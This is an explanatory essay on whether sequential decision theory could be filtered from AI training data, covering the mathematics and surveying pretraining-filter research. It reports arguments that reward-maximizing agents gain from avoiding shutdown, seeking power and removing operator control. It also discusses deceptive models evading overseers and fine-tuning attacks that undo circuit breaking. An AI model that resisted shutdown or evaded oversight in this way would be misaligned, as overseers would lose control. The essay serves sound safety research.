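# Whether sequential decision theory could be filtered from an AI system's training data or would be rederived

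## What sequential decision theory is, and why anyone would keep it from an AI system

Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions over time when each choice affects later ones. It covers dynamic programming, optimal control and reinforcement learning, which were developed by different communities but share one central equation. Engineers use it to steer spacecraft, retailers to decide when to reorder stock, and AI developers to train game-playing programs and, more recently, chatbots and software agents.

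Some researchers think an AI system would be safer if it did not know certain things, and that the simplest way to ensure this is to leave the relevant documents out of its training data. The usual candidates are virology and cyberattack techniques. Sequential decision theory is a less obvious candidate because it harms nobody by itself, but it helps with planning toward almost any goal, including goals the system's makers never intended. Whether leaving it out would help depends on how much of it a filter could find and remove, and on whether a capable system would work it out again from the mathematics that remained.

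### A driver and a fuel gauge

A driver commutes every day and dislikes stopping for fuel. Each morning the fuel warning light is either off or on, and these are the two *states*. In either state, the driver can take one of two *actions*, stopping for fuel or driving on. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that scores the day. In this example, stopping for fuel scores −3 and running dry on the road scores −20.

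The last ingredient is the *transition probabilities*, the chance of each state tomorrow given today's state and action. If the light is off and the driver drives on, there is a 50% chance that the light comes on by the next morning. If the light is on and the driver drives on, there is a 10% chance of running dry, after which a recovery service fills the tank; otherwise the light is still on the next day. Stopping for fuel always leaves the light off the next day.

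States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action, not on how the driver reached that state. A modeller can work within this restriction by including anything that matters in the state, such as a slow leak in the tank.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "stop whenever the light is on". A *value function* assigns each state a number, the total future reward the driver can expect from there, either under a given policy or under the best one. The *Bellman equation*, which takes its name from the American mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the best value of one state to the values of the states that can follow it:

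V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + g × (expected V of the next state) ]

The state today is s, and a is an available action. V(s) is the value of s if the driver acts as well as possible from now on. The term r(s,a) is the average reward that action a brings today. The discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards. At 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a point today, and a point the day after is worth 0.81. "Expected V of the next state" is the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. "Max over a" means computing the bracket for every action and keeping the largest result.

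With g at 0.9, the driver's equation has one solution, in which V is about −9.3 when the light is off and −11.4 when it is on. The second figure comes from comparing the driver's two choices when the light is on. Stopping costs 3 now and leaves the light off, which gives −3 + 0.9 × (−9.3), or about −11.4. Driving on costs 2 today on average (a 10% chance of losing 20), but it will probably leave the light on, which gives −2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × (−9.3) + 0.9 × (−11.4)), or about −12.1. So the driver should stop even though driving on costs less today, and sequential decision theory exists to handle this kind of trade-off.

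### Known models and unknown ones

Dynamic programming, optimal control and reinforcement learning differ mainly in what the decision-maker knows and in whether time moves in steps or continuously. Dynamic programming assumes that the driver knows all the probabilities and that time moves in steps. Suppose the commute ends after 30 days. The method starts on the last morning, when there are no later mornings to consider, finds the best action for each state, stores the resulting values, and steps back one morning. Thirty mornings with two actions each allow just over a billion sequences of choices, but working backward takes only 120 small calculations (30 mornings × two states × two actions).

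Optimal control, in its classical form, also assumes a known model, but time runs continuously and a differential equation describes how the state changes. The driver must now decide how hard to press the accelerator at every instant of a hilly journey to burn the least fuel. The answer is a curve of pedal pressure over time, and the classical way to find it is the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that looks for best curves as ordinary calculus looks for best points. Control engineers also work in discrete steps, so the distinction between optimal control and dynamic programming is partly a matter of custom.

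Reinforcement learning does not require a known model. The driver might borrow a car, for example, and not know how often its warning light means trouble. One standard method keeps a score for every pair of state and action. After each day, the driver moves the score for that day's state and action slightly toward the reward received plus g times the best score in the next state. If the driver keeps trying every pair and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, the scores converge to the values given by the Bellman equation.

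The method is the same whether the rewards stand for fuel stops, profits, cured patients or captured territory.

### The case for withholding it

That indifference to the goal is the source of the worry. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) warns about systems that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people do. It argues that if an advanced reinforcement learning system's objective is to maximize its reward, and its operators may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove the operators' control. The paper extends the argument to long-term planning agents in general, and adds that testing is unlikely to expose the tendency in a sufficiently capable one.

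Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explain how planning can become dangerous in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). An agent that maximizes the sum of its future rewards does better if nobody switches it off, so staying on becomes part of its best policy. Acquiring power and resources also helps it get more reward, whatever the rewards are for, so the agent can be dangerous even if its original goal is harmless.

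They then say that agency depends on affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes knowledge. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most of the risk of losing control. One way to limit intelligence is to train a system on a restricted dataset for a single task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants discussed, makes a similar division into autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its example of a system that is easy to control is AlphaFold, which is very good at predicting how proteins fold and does nothing else.

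The same reasoning could justify withholding sequential decision theory. A system that predicts protein structures or proposes new alloys needs chemistry, statistics and calculus, but it less obviously needs a general method for choosing actions to reach a goal. Without one, it would be less able to pursue a wrong objective given to it by a bug or a bad instruction.

A scientific assistant would still lose something useful, because choosing which experiment to run next, given what the last one showed, is itself a sequential decision problem. Filtering the training text would also leave other ways to produce a system that plans or acts as an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities and holds no long-term plans, but they concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. A user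 could also attach an ordinary planning program, since dynamic programming for a small problem takes a few lines of code. And a developer can train a model by reinforcement learning even if the model has never read about it.

### Filtering what a model reads

Withholding knowledge from a language model requires intervening early in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The *Singapore Consensus* identifies pretraining as the key stage at which models form their core knowledge. Later stages mostly shape how the model behaves.

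A pretraining filter removes chosen documents or passages from the training text before pretraining begins. Its precision is the share of removed text that was on target, and its recall is the share of on-target text that it removed. If a filter throws out 1,000 documents and 800 of them are about sequential decision theory, its precision is 80%. If the collection held 2,000 such documents, its recall is 40%, and the model still reads the other 1,200.

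Recall is harder to be sure of. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, notes that it is difficult to guarantee that nothing slips through in datasets this large. The update adds that filtering may work better against complex harmful abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Sequential decision theory does not fit neatly into either category, because its core fits on one line but using it well on a hard problem takes skill. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that nobody yet understands which types of capability this kind of curation works for.

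### The nearest proposals

Two web searches and one search of research preprints turned up no proposal to remove planning or decision theory from training text, though one may exist in a forum thread or an internal document. They did turn up proposals to filter other subjects from training text, and proposals to address the same worry by other methods.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made the best-known argument of the first kind. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* (2023), Millidge argues that a model with hidden bad goals would need certain knowledge to deceive its overseers. It would have to know that it is a model in training, how the training procedure works, how training differs from deployment, and what the overseers are looking for. Removing the documents that explain these things would make deception much less likely to succeed on the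 first attempt. The simplest version of the proposal removes the main AI safety forums and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, which Millidge guesses would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material. When a commenter objected that filtering out whole sites was too crude, Millidge agreed that this was the "broadest and crudest thing that will work" and welcomed narrower targeting.

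Such a filter would remove much of reinforcement learning as a side effect, but leave control engineering and operations research (the mathematics of running organisations efficiently) largely untouched. The more important difference is in the kind of knowledge removed. Millidge considers the objection that a very capable system could infer whatever the filter removed, and replies that nobody knows this for sure and that the information is almost certainly not derivable from scratch. That is plausible for facts about how a particular laboratory tests its models, because they are accidents of history that can't be deduced without evidence. The reply is much weaker for the Bellman equation, which follows from definitions and probability.

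*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a later experiment on language models of 6.9 billion parameters, whose pretraining text contained varying amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour notably more common, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Adding text may therefore achieve some of what Millidge wanted from removing it. These results concern how a model tends to act and have little bearing on whether it can use a theorem.

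Stephen Casper makes a broader proposal in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), arguing that AI systems in high-stakes settings should know only what they need for their intended application. Developers can do this by whitelisting, where the model learns only the desired material, such as a chemistry model trained only on chemistry, or by blacklisting, where they remove particular things. Casper favours working on the training data or the model's internals because evidence suggests that fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after pretraining, leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place.

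Casper raises two doubts about data curation. Models can probably learn to do bad things from text that looks benign, and models that read only strictly curated text may not be clever enough to be useful. A commenter on the post, aog, expanded on the first doubt, noting that some hazardous knowledge comes from combining many innocuous documents, such as ordinary textbooks on biology and computer science. Sequential decision theory is close to an extreme case, since it builds on ordinary textbook probability and calculus. Casper also sets a demanding test, which is that a well-scoped model should remain bad at the forbidden subject even when shown the relevant papers. A user could paste the whole Bellman equation into a prompt, whereas a virology protocol runs to many pages of hard-won detail.

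Casper's examples of what to leave out include virology, nuclear physics, human psychology and some coding skills. Another proposal, *on excluding dangerous information from training*, names cybersecurity, biological risks, AI safety and energy production. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant consider leaving out information about people, a subject as pervasive as planning. They argue that a system that does not model humans is less likely to fool its human auditors, and that a bug in it is less likely to produce the worst outcomes. They admit that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever set them.

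Two proposals address planning through regulation, without changing the training data. Cohen and colleagues want to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, would regulate systems by what they do on their own.

### Vocabulary, theorems and the ability to plan

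"Removing sequential decision theory" could mean removing its vocabulary. A filter could delete every document that contains "Bellman equation" or "Markov decision process" and still leave the ideas in the training data. Control engineers write about the "cost-to-go", which is a value function with the sign reversed, and economists solve the same problems when they work out how much a household should save each year. A model trained only on these texts would still learn nearly all of the theory, without some of its usual terms.

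Filtering out sequential decision theory could also mean removing its theorems and methods: the Bellman equation under any name, the backward calculation, the conditions that a best trajectory must satisfy, and the rules for learning from experience. This is the sense in which we can ask whether the theory could be filtered out or rederived, because a filter can target a theorem and a reasoner can derive it again.

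The third possibility is removing the ability to plan. People fed horses, provisioned ships and fought campaigns for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the theory, and the driver with the warning light can choose sensibly without an equation. Ordinary text is full of plans, in recipes, travel guides, military histories and novels. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing is imitating agents, and picks up their goals and strategies along with their language. A filter aimed at textbooks would not prevent that. The theory adds a way to compute the best plan when intuition fails, and a way to build and train other systems that plan. Removing it would do little against an AI system that schemes as a clever person might, but it might help against systems that plan better than people can or that design their own successors.

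## How much scientific text contains it

A filter for the theorems and methods of sequential decision theory would have to find them in text from dozens of fields, only a few of which use the theory's own vocabulary. This text has three layers. The *named layer* is papers and textbooks that discuss the theory in its usual terms. The *renamed layer* is text from other sciences that uses the same mathematics with different words and notation. The *code layer* is programs and worked examples that use the theory's methods without discussing them. Researchers have used different methods to count parts of the named layer. Nobody seems to have published a count of the other two.

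### Text that names the theory

Most of the named layer comes from papers in reinforcement learning, control engineering and operations research. A reader can usually recognise these papers by a phrase in the title or abstract, such as "Markov decision process", "optimal control" or "dynamic programming".

The best recent count for reinforcement learning comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which used titles and keywords to label the topics of 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, but the total rose from 2,445 to 19,800, so their share grew only from 5.6% to 6.1%. The 2025 figure includes sub-topics such as offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning, while the plain label "reinforcement learning"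 covers about 595 papers, or 3%. Both counts could miss a paper that trains a language model by reinforcement learning but is presented as a paper about reasoning.

*Sixty Years of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control* (Chertovskih, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, contains 127,772 articles from 1962 to 2021 with both "control" and "theory" in the title, abstract or keywords. This count is too broad because much control theory is about keeping a system stable and involves no optimization. It is also too narrow because the search covered only English-language journal articles in engineering, mathematics and computer science, which leaves out books, conference papers and nearly all of the renamed layer.

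In a separate, narrower search, they found 1,025 articles on the Maximum Principle, a condition that the best trajectory in an optimal control problem must satisfy. These articles made up 0.8% of the control theory total and appeared in 397 journals, 62% of which published only one. Excluding the ten journals with the most articles on the principle would remove only 27% of those articles.

The share of operations research that contains sequential decision theory is harder to estimate. Mustafee and Katsaliaki, in *Classification of the Existing Knowledge Base of OR/MS Research and Practice*, collected 290,141 author keywords from 82,029 articles published in 26 journals between 1990 and September 2019. After they merged variant forms, the six most frequent keywords were scheduling, heuristics, data envelopment analysis (a way of comparing the efficiency of organisations), supply chain management,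 optimization and simulation. The sixth occurred 1,654 times, so "dynamic programming" was a keyword on at most about 2% of the articles. More than half of all keyword uses came from terms that occurred fewer than 30 times each, so even a long list of search terms would miss a lot.

Keywords are also a poor guide to what a paper contains. A paper about when to reorder stock deals with a sequential decision problem, whatever keywords its author chooses. *Operations Research*, a retrospective on 5,440 articles that the journal of the same name published between 1952 and 2019, identifies inventory as the most studied problem. In the last ten years of that period, dynamic programming was the most used method.

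Preprint counts are more current. Authors who post on the server arXiv file each paper under one or more subjects, and the server publishes monthly lists. *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025) has at least 670 entries for the subject Optimization and Control. *Authors and titles for December 2025* (2025) has 5,171 for all of mathematics, so if the two months were alike, about one mathematics paper in eight belongs to this subject. But the subject also covers linear programming and other optimization without a sequence of decisions, and a title such as "Asynchronous Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion for Multi-Agent Coordination", on the October list, doesn't show whether the paper contains a Bellman equation.

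The server's engineering section includes a neighbouring subject, Systems and Control. *Authors and titles for eess.SY in Mar 2025* (2025) lists 719 entries for it. According to *Article statistics for 2025* (2025), the whole section received 1,162 articles that month, plus others cross-listed from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning has no subject of its own on the server, and most of its papers are filed under machine learning or artificial intelligence.

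Adding these figures together would count many papers twice and mix different years. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, could give a consistent total because it automatically assigns research topics to works and lets users filter by topic. Someone could count the distinct works each year under the topics that cover reinforcement learning, optimal control and dynamic programming, then divide by the total number of works that year. The result would still cover only the named layer.

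### The same mathematics under other names

Sequential decision theory takes other forms besides control engineers' "cost-to-go" and economists' household savings problem. Macroeconomics textbooks derive an *Euler equation*, which balances the benefit of spending a little more today against the benefit of saving it for next year. Differentiating a Bellman equation gives the same result. In speech recognition and digital communications, the *Viterbi algorithm* finds the most likely sequence of words or bits behind a noisy signal. At each moment it stores the probability of the best path to each possible state, then uses these probabilities to calculate the next moment's. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of probabilities into the addition of rewards, as in a sequential decision problem.

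Warehouse managers learn to wait until stock falls below a lower mark and then order up to a higher one. Under common assumptions about costs, this rule is the optimal policy of a Markov decision process whose state is the stock on the shelf. Some ecologists model a foraging animal's choice between a safe patch with little food and a rich patch with predators. In these models, the state is the animal's energy reserves and the reward is survival. In medicine, adaptive treatment rules base a patient's second treatment on the response to the first. Statisticians who estimate such rules from trial data often start with the last decision and work back.

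Three cases can be matched term by term to the Bellman equation that solved the driver's fuel problem, so the resemblance is more than general.

**Sequence alignment.** Biologists compare two stretches of DNA by lining them up and leaving gaps where one has letters that the other lacks. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm finds the best line-up with this recursion:

F(i,j) = max of [ s(i,j) + F(i−1, j−1), −d + F(i−1, j), −d + F(i, j−1) ]

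Here F(i,j) is the best total score for aligning the first i letters of one sequence with the first j letters of the other, s(i,j) is the score for pairing letter i with letter j, and d is the penalty for a gap. If the alignment is done from the right-hand end, the state is the number of letters still to align in each sequence. The three actions are to pair the last remaining letter of each sequence, to leave a gap in the first sequence, or to leave a gap in the second.

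Aligning two sequences has the same structure as the driver's fuel problem, but without chance. Suppose the sequences are GAT and GT, a matching pair scores 1, and a mismatched pair or a gap scores −1. Pairing the two Ts scores 1 and leaves GA to align with G, which scores at best 0 (one match and one gap), for a total of 1. Putting a gap opposite the T in GAT or the T in GT instead gives at best −1 or −2, respectively. So the best alignment pairs the Ts, leaves the A opposite a gap and pairs the Gs.

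**Option pricing.** An American put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price K on any day up to an expiry date. A standard method assumes that the share price moves up or down by a set proportion each period, and works back from the expiry date:

V(S,t) = max of [ K − S, g × ( p × V(up, t+1) + (1−p) × V(down, t+1) ) ]

S is today's share price, and "up" and "down" are the two possible prices next period. The state is the price and the date, and the actions are to exercise the option or hold it. Exercising pays K − S and ends the problem. Holding pays nothing today and is worth the discounted average of the two later values.

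Let K be 100 and the share price 90, with one period left, in which the price will rise to 99 or fall to 81. With interest at 1% a period, g is 1/1.01 and p is 55%. Holding is worth (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 19) / 1.01, or about 9.01, while exercising now pays 10, so the holder should exercise. The probability p is the value that makes the share's average return equal to the interest rate, not a forecast. The recursion works the same way whatever the probabilities mean.

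**Dopamine.** Neuroscientists use an equation for the *reward prediction error*, the difference between what an animal expected and what it got:

error = r + g × V(next state) − V(state)

V is the animal's prediction of future reward, and r is the reward that has just arrived. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy has no maximum, because there is nothing to choose, and sets V(state) equal to the average of r + g × V(next state). The average error is therefore zero in every state exactly when the predictions satisfy that equation. Raising a prediction after a positive error and lowering it after a negative one moves the predictions toward the solution, much as the driver of the borrowed car adjusted the scores.

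Recordings from monkeys fit this closely. Let a drop of juice be worth 1 and g be nearly 1. When juice arrives without warning, the error is 1, and dopamine neurons fire in a burst. After the monkey learns that a light comes before the juice, the prediction is already 1 when the juice arrives, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the neurons fire at their usual rate. They now burst when the light appears, since nothing predicted it. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is −1 and firing drops.

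| Bellman equation | Sequence alignment | American put option | Dopamine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Letters left to align in each sequence | Share price and date | The animal's situation, such as the light being on |
| Action | Pair two letters or leave a gap | Exercise or hold | Whatever the animal already does |
| Reward | Pair score or gap penalty | K − S on exercise, otherwise nothing | Juice |
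| Discount factor g | 1 | 1 / (1 + interest rate) | Slightly below 1 |
| Expected next value | Best score for the shorter sequences | Average over the two possible prices | Estimated from one experienced next state |
| Maximum over actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value | F(i,j) | Price of the option | Predicted future reward |

Texts in the three fields differ in how explicitly they state the connection to sequential decision theory. Papers on reward prediction error often mention reinforcement learning, and textbooks on sequence alignment usually call the method dynamic programming. A finance text may present the option recursion as a "binomial tree" and use none of the theory's terms.

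There seems to be no published estimate of how much text belongs to the renamed layer. An estimate could start with OpenAlex, which can list every topic with more than, say, 1,000 works. But a topic describes what a paper is about, not which methods it contains. A genome study would get a genomics topic whether it prints the alignment recursion or only mentions the program that ran it. Someone would therefore have to read a random sample of papers from each field.

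If 40 papers in a sample of 400 contained the recursion, the true share would probably lie between 7% and 13%. If only one paper in a thousand in a field contained it, a sample of 400 would most likely include none, and the readers would need thousands of papers. They would also need to agree on what counts, because a manual can state the warehouse rule, which answers a sequential decision problem, without giving the method. A sensible test is whether the text contains enough to write down the recursion, which means a state, a choice, an immediate score and the value of what remains.

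### Code and worked examples

Suppose someone has to give 6 pence in change with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4 pence. Taking the largest coin first gives 4 + 1 + 1, but two 3s are better. A program can find the best answer by working out the fewest coins for every amount from 1 pence upward and storing each result. For 6 pence, it looks up the results for 5, 3 and 2 pence (two coins, one coin and two coins), picks the smallest and adds one.

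This is dynamic programming in a few lines. The state is the amount still owed, the action is the next coin, and each coin adds 1 to the total being minimized. Solutions to programming contests contain many variations, such as packing a bag, cutting up a metal rod or turning one word into another. The solutions seldom explain the method, because contestants write them for a program that checks only the output.

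Game software uses it too. A common way to move a character around obstacles is to calculate each map square's distance to the goal by adding the length of the step to each neighbouring square to that neighbour's own distance, and taking the smallest total. A chess program scores a position from the scores of the positions that each move leads to, with an opponent in place of chance. Worked examples can use it without any code, as when a business-school exercise plans a factory's production from December back to January.

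Language models train on a lot of code. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open pretraining corpus of 3,059 billion tokens (words and word fragments), of which 411 billion, or 13%, are code from a collection called The Stack. A larger version of The Stack holds about 545 million files, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023). Nobody seems to have published the share of those files that contain dynamic programming, but even one in a thousand would be more than half a million files.

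A keyword search would give a bad estimate. Contest programmers often call their table of stored answers "dp", but in Android apps "dp" is a unit of screen size, and a game's path-finding code is more likely to use a name like "cost so far". Researchers could get a better count by writing a program to flag files that contain a loop or recursive function computing each stored value as the best of several earlier values plus a cost. They could then read random samples of the flagged and unflagged files to see how often the program was wrong. Some contest sites tag their problems by method, so counting the solutions to problems tagged as dynamic programming would give a minimum for contest solutions.

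### Inside a pretraining corpus

Bibliographic counts measure what scientists publish, but a model learns from the mixture of text its developer assembles. Scientific papers make up 70 billion tokens of *Dolma*, about 2.3% of the total. Elazar and colleagues found a much larger share in another corpus, RedPajama, where arxiv.org alone accounts for more than 12%. Two models of the same size could therefore be trained on very different amounts of the named layer. It also appears outside scientific papers, in lecture notes, blog posts, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer sites.

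Counting phrases is the direct way to measure this. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that can search a trillion tokens for a phrase of any length. In the example query on infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation page, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama. The documentation also lists a larger index of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

No published counts for "Bellman equation", "Markov decision process" or "optimal control" seem to exist, although anyone could produce them in an afternoon. The number of occurrences would be a poor guide to the number of documents, because one textbook can use a phrase hundreds of times. An exact search would also miss plurals and differently capitalized forms. Some phrases are ambiguous, since philosophers and economists also use "value function" where no sequence of decisions is involved.

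The tools that Elazar and colleagues built would help with some of this, because they can count the documents that contain a phrase or a combination of terms, such as "Bellman" together with "equation" or "recursion". The sixteen analyses the team ran cover topics such as document length, toxic language and leaked test questions, and do not sort text by scientific subject.

Duplicates also complicate the count. About half the documents in RedPajama are copies of others, as are over 60% of those in the corpus The Pile. Estimating how many separate sources discuss the theory requires removing duplicates, but estimating how often it would appear in a model's training data requires keeping them.

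Until someone runs these queries, only a rough estimate is possible. Suppose one scientific paper in a hundred belongs to the named layer. This is probably an overestimate, since reinforcement learning accounts for only about 6% of papers at the AI conferences where it is most common, and a corpus of scientific papers also includes a great deal of medicine and biology. The scientific papers in Dolma would then contain about 700 million tokens of named text, which is roughly 500 million words, or 5,000 long books. That is about 0.02% of Dolma. A developer could delete all of it without noticeably shrinking the training data, and the model would still train on the 411 billion tokens of code.

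## How pretraining filters work and what they have removed

Removing a small topic discards little training data, but a filter still has to find the relevant text, and the model may still know more about the topic than its developer hoped. Since 2025, several teams have tested filtering on other subjects, mostly hazardous biology and medicine. They usually train one model on filtered text and a similar one on unfiltered text, then compare the two on the *forget domain* (the knowledge they tried to remove) and the *retained domain* (the knowledge they tried to keep).

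Much of this work concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download and fine-tune such a model, so the teams also measure how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning brings back. This measurement is useful even if nobody plans to tamper with the model, because a model that regains a subject after training on a few articles was probably close to having that knowledge already.

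### Keywords, then a classifier

The largest of these experiments is reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They wanted to remove knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon, and used 24,453 research papers as examples of it. Their filter starts with a *blocklist* of suspicious terms. To build it, they had a language model extract scientific terms from about 15,000 of the papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They also dropped terms that were too common in harmless biology papers. The final list has 6,178 entries, including obvious ones like "filoviruses" and ordinary ones like "bioinformatics".

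About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest can go to a *classifier*, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to be about the targeted subject. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Matching words takes so little compute that the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

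On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on ordinary web text was probably much lower. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier, and removing only documents it rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, reduced this to 0.94%. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless. The team preferred removing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones.

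They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The standard test for the filtered knowledge is multiple choice, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team threw out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model with the blocklist filter scored 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team also ran a version in which the models never saw the options and the answer they rated most probable counted as their choice. In this version, filtering lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than chance. It reduced the average score on general tests by about half a percentage point.

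Next, the team fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did the same to models protected by *circuit breaking*, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

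The filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was given to them. For each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, a language model wrote a question that a non-expert could answer only by reading the abstract. The filtered models did well on these questions when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering alone therefore fails the test that Casper set for a well-scoped model. Circuit breaking did make the models worse at reading such abstracts, but every defence failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

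The team also asked why filtering works for biology when other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes makes models easier to provoke. They suggest that toxicity is a tendency a model can show without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. If so, filtering should work best on subjects that few documents teach. Sequential decision theory is doubtfully one of them, because it also appears under other names and in code.

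### Scoring every document

O'Brien and colleagues used keywords to limit how many documents their classifier had to score. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, instead scored every document with a classifier. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they tried six ways of recognising information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so they could remove it.

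The method that used the least compute searched for the names of particular dangerous things. Another learned which words and pairs of words tend to appear in hazardous text. A third compared two language models, one of which had extra training on hazardous documents. If that model predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document was probably hazardous. The methods that used the most compute gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written description of the forbidden content and asked it to judge each document. Another method trained a much smaller model on labelled examples to make the same judgement.

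They ranked the methods by *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, with 44% precision and 98% recall, scores 0.61. The large model reached 0.96 and the small one 0.94. But a language model had written the test documents, and real web pages are more varied. When the team used the large model to double-check the small one's decisions, the resulting filter slightly increased, rather than reduced, accuracy on hazardous questions. A high score on such a test set is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

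The small classifier alone did best. It cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The reduction was modest, and even the unfiltered model knew little about these subjects. Results for prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop. Results for mathematics rose at some filter settings and fell at others, so it is unclear whether the filter damaged them. Chen and colleagues suggest using the same approach on research about how AI systems could deceive or sabotage, which is close to what Millidge proposed.

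### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to delete or keep each one in full, for example a page about indoor farming with one sentence on food poisoning. Keeping such sentences can matter, because models can learn from scattered text. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this case to argue that developers should filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the closest subject that the filter should preserve.

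No large body of text had a medical or non-medical label on every token, so the researchers made one with a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labelling an entire corpus this way would take too much compute, so they used a labelled sample to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier reads text in both directions, because the meaning of a word like "virus" can depend on the words on either side. Its F1 score on educational web pages was 0.89.

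A developer can filter the marked tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still sees them, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. *Removal* also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Suppose "meloxicam" is marked in the sentence "The vet prescribed meloxicam and the dog slept." Under loss masking, the model gets no practice at predicting "meloxicam", but it sees the drug's name while learning to predict "slept", and may learn something about the drug from that. Under removal, it sees only the placeholder where the name was.

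Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*. They took a filtered model's *loss* on medical text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest models, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning the filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew.

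These ratios exaggerate the difference a user would notice, because loss improves slowly as computation grows. Exam scores are easier to interpret. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and made no noticeable difference in other subjects.

To test how much the classifier's mistakes mattered, Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of its labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text partly compensated for this, because a large enough model can still learn the retained subjects from what is left.

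They also note that their classifier looks for text about medicine, while they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, some of which may not be about medicine. The trend could also reverse for much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few fragments a filter misses or from examples in a prompt.

### Storing a subject where it can be erased

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) designed *selective gradient masking* to tolerate labelling mistakes. It is a form of *gradient routing*, which leaves the unwanted text in the training data but controls which parameters learn from it.

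Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain. In the team's main experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block. The developer also labels some documents as clearly on target or clearly off target and leaves a large remainder unsorted. During training, the developer calculates a *gradient* for each batch of text, which gives the change to every parameter that would improve the model's predictions.

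The method treats each kind of text differently:

- **On target:** it sets the gradient to zero outside the reserved part, so only that part learns.
- **Off target:** it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- **Unsorted:** it trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which erases whatever they stored.

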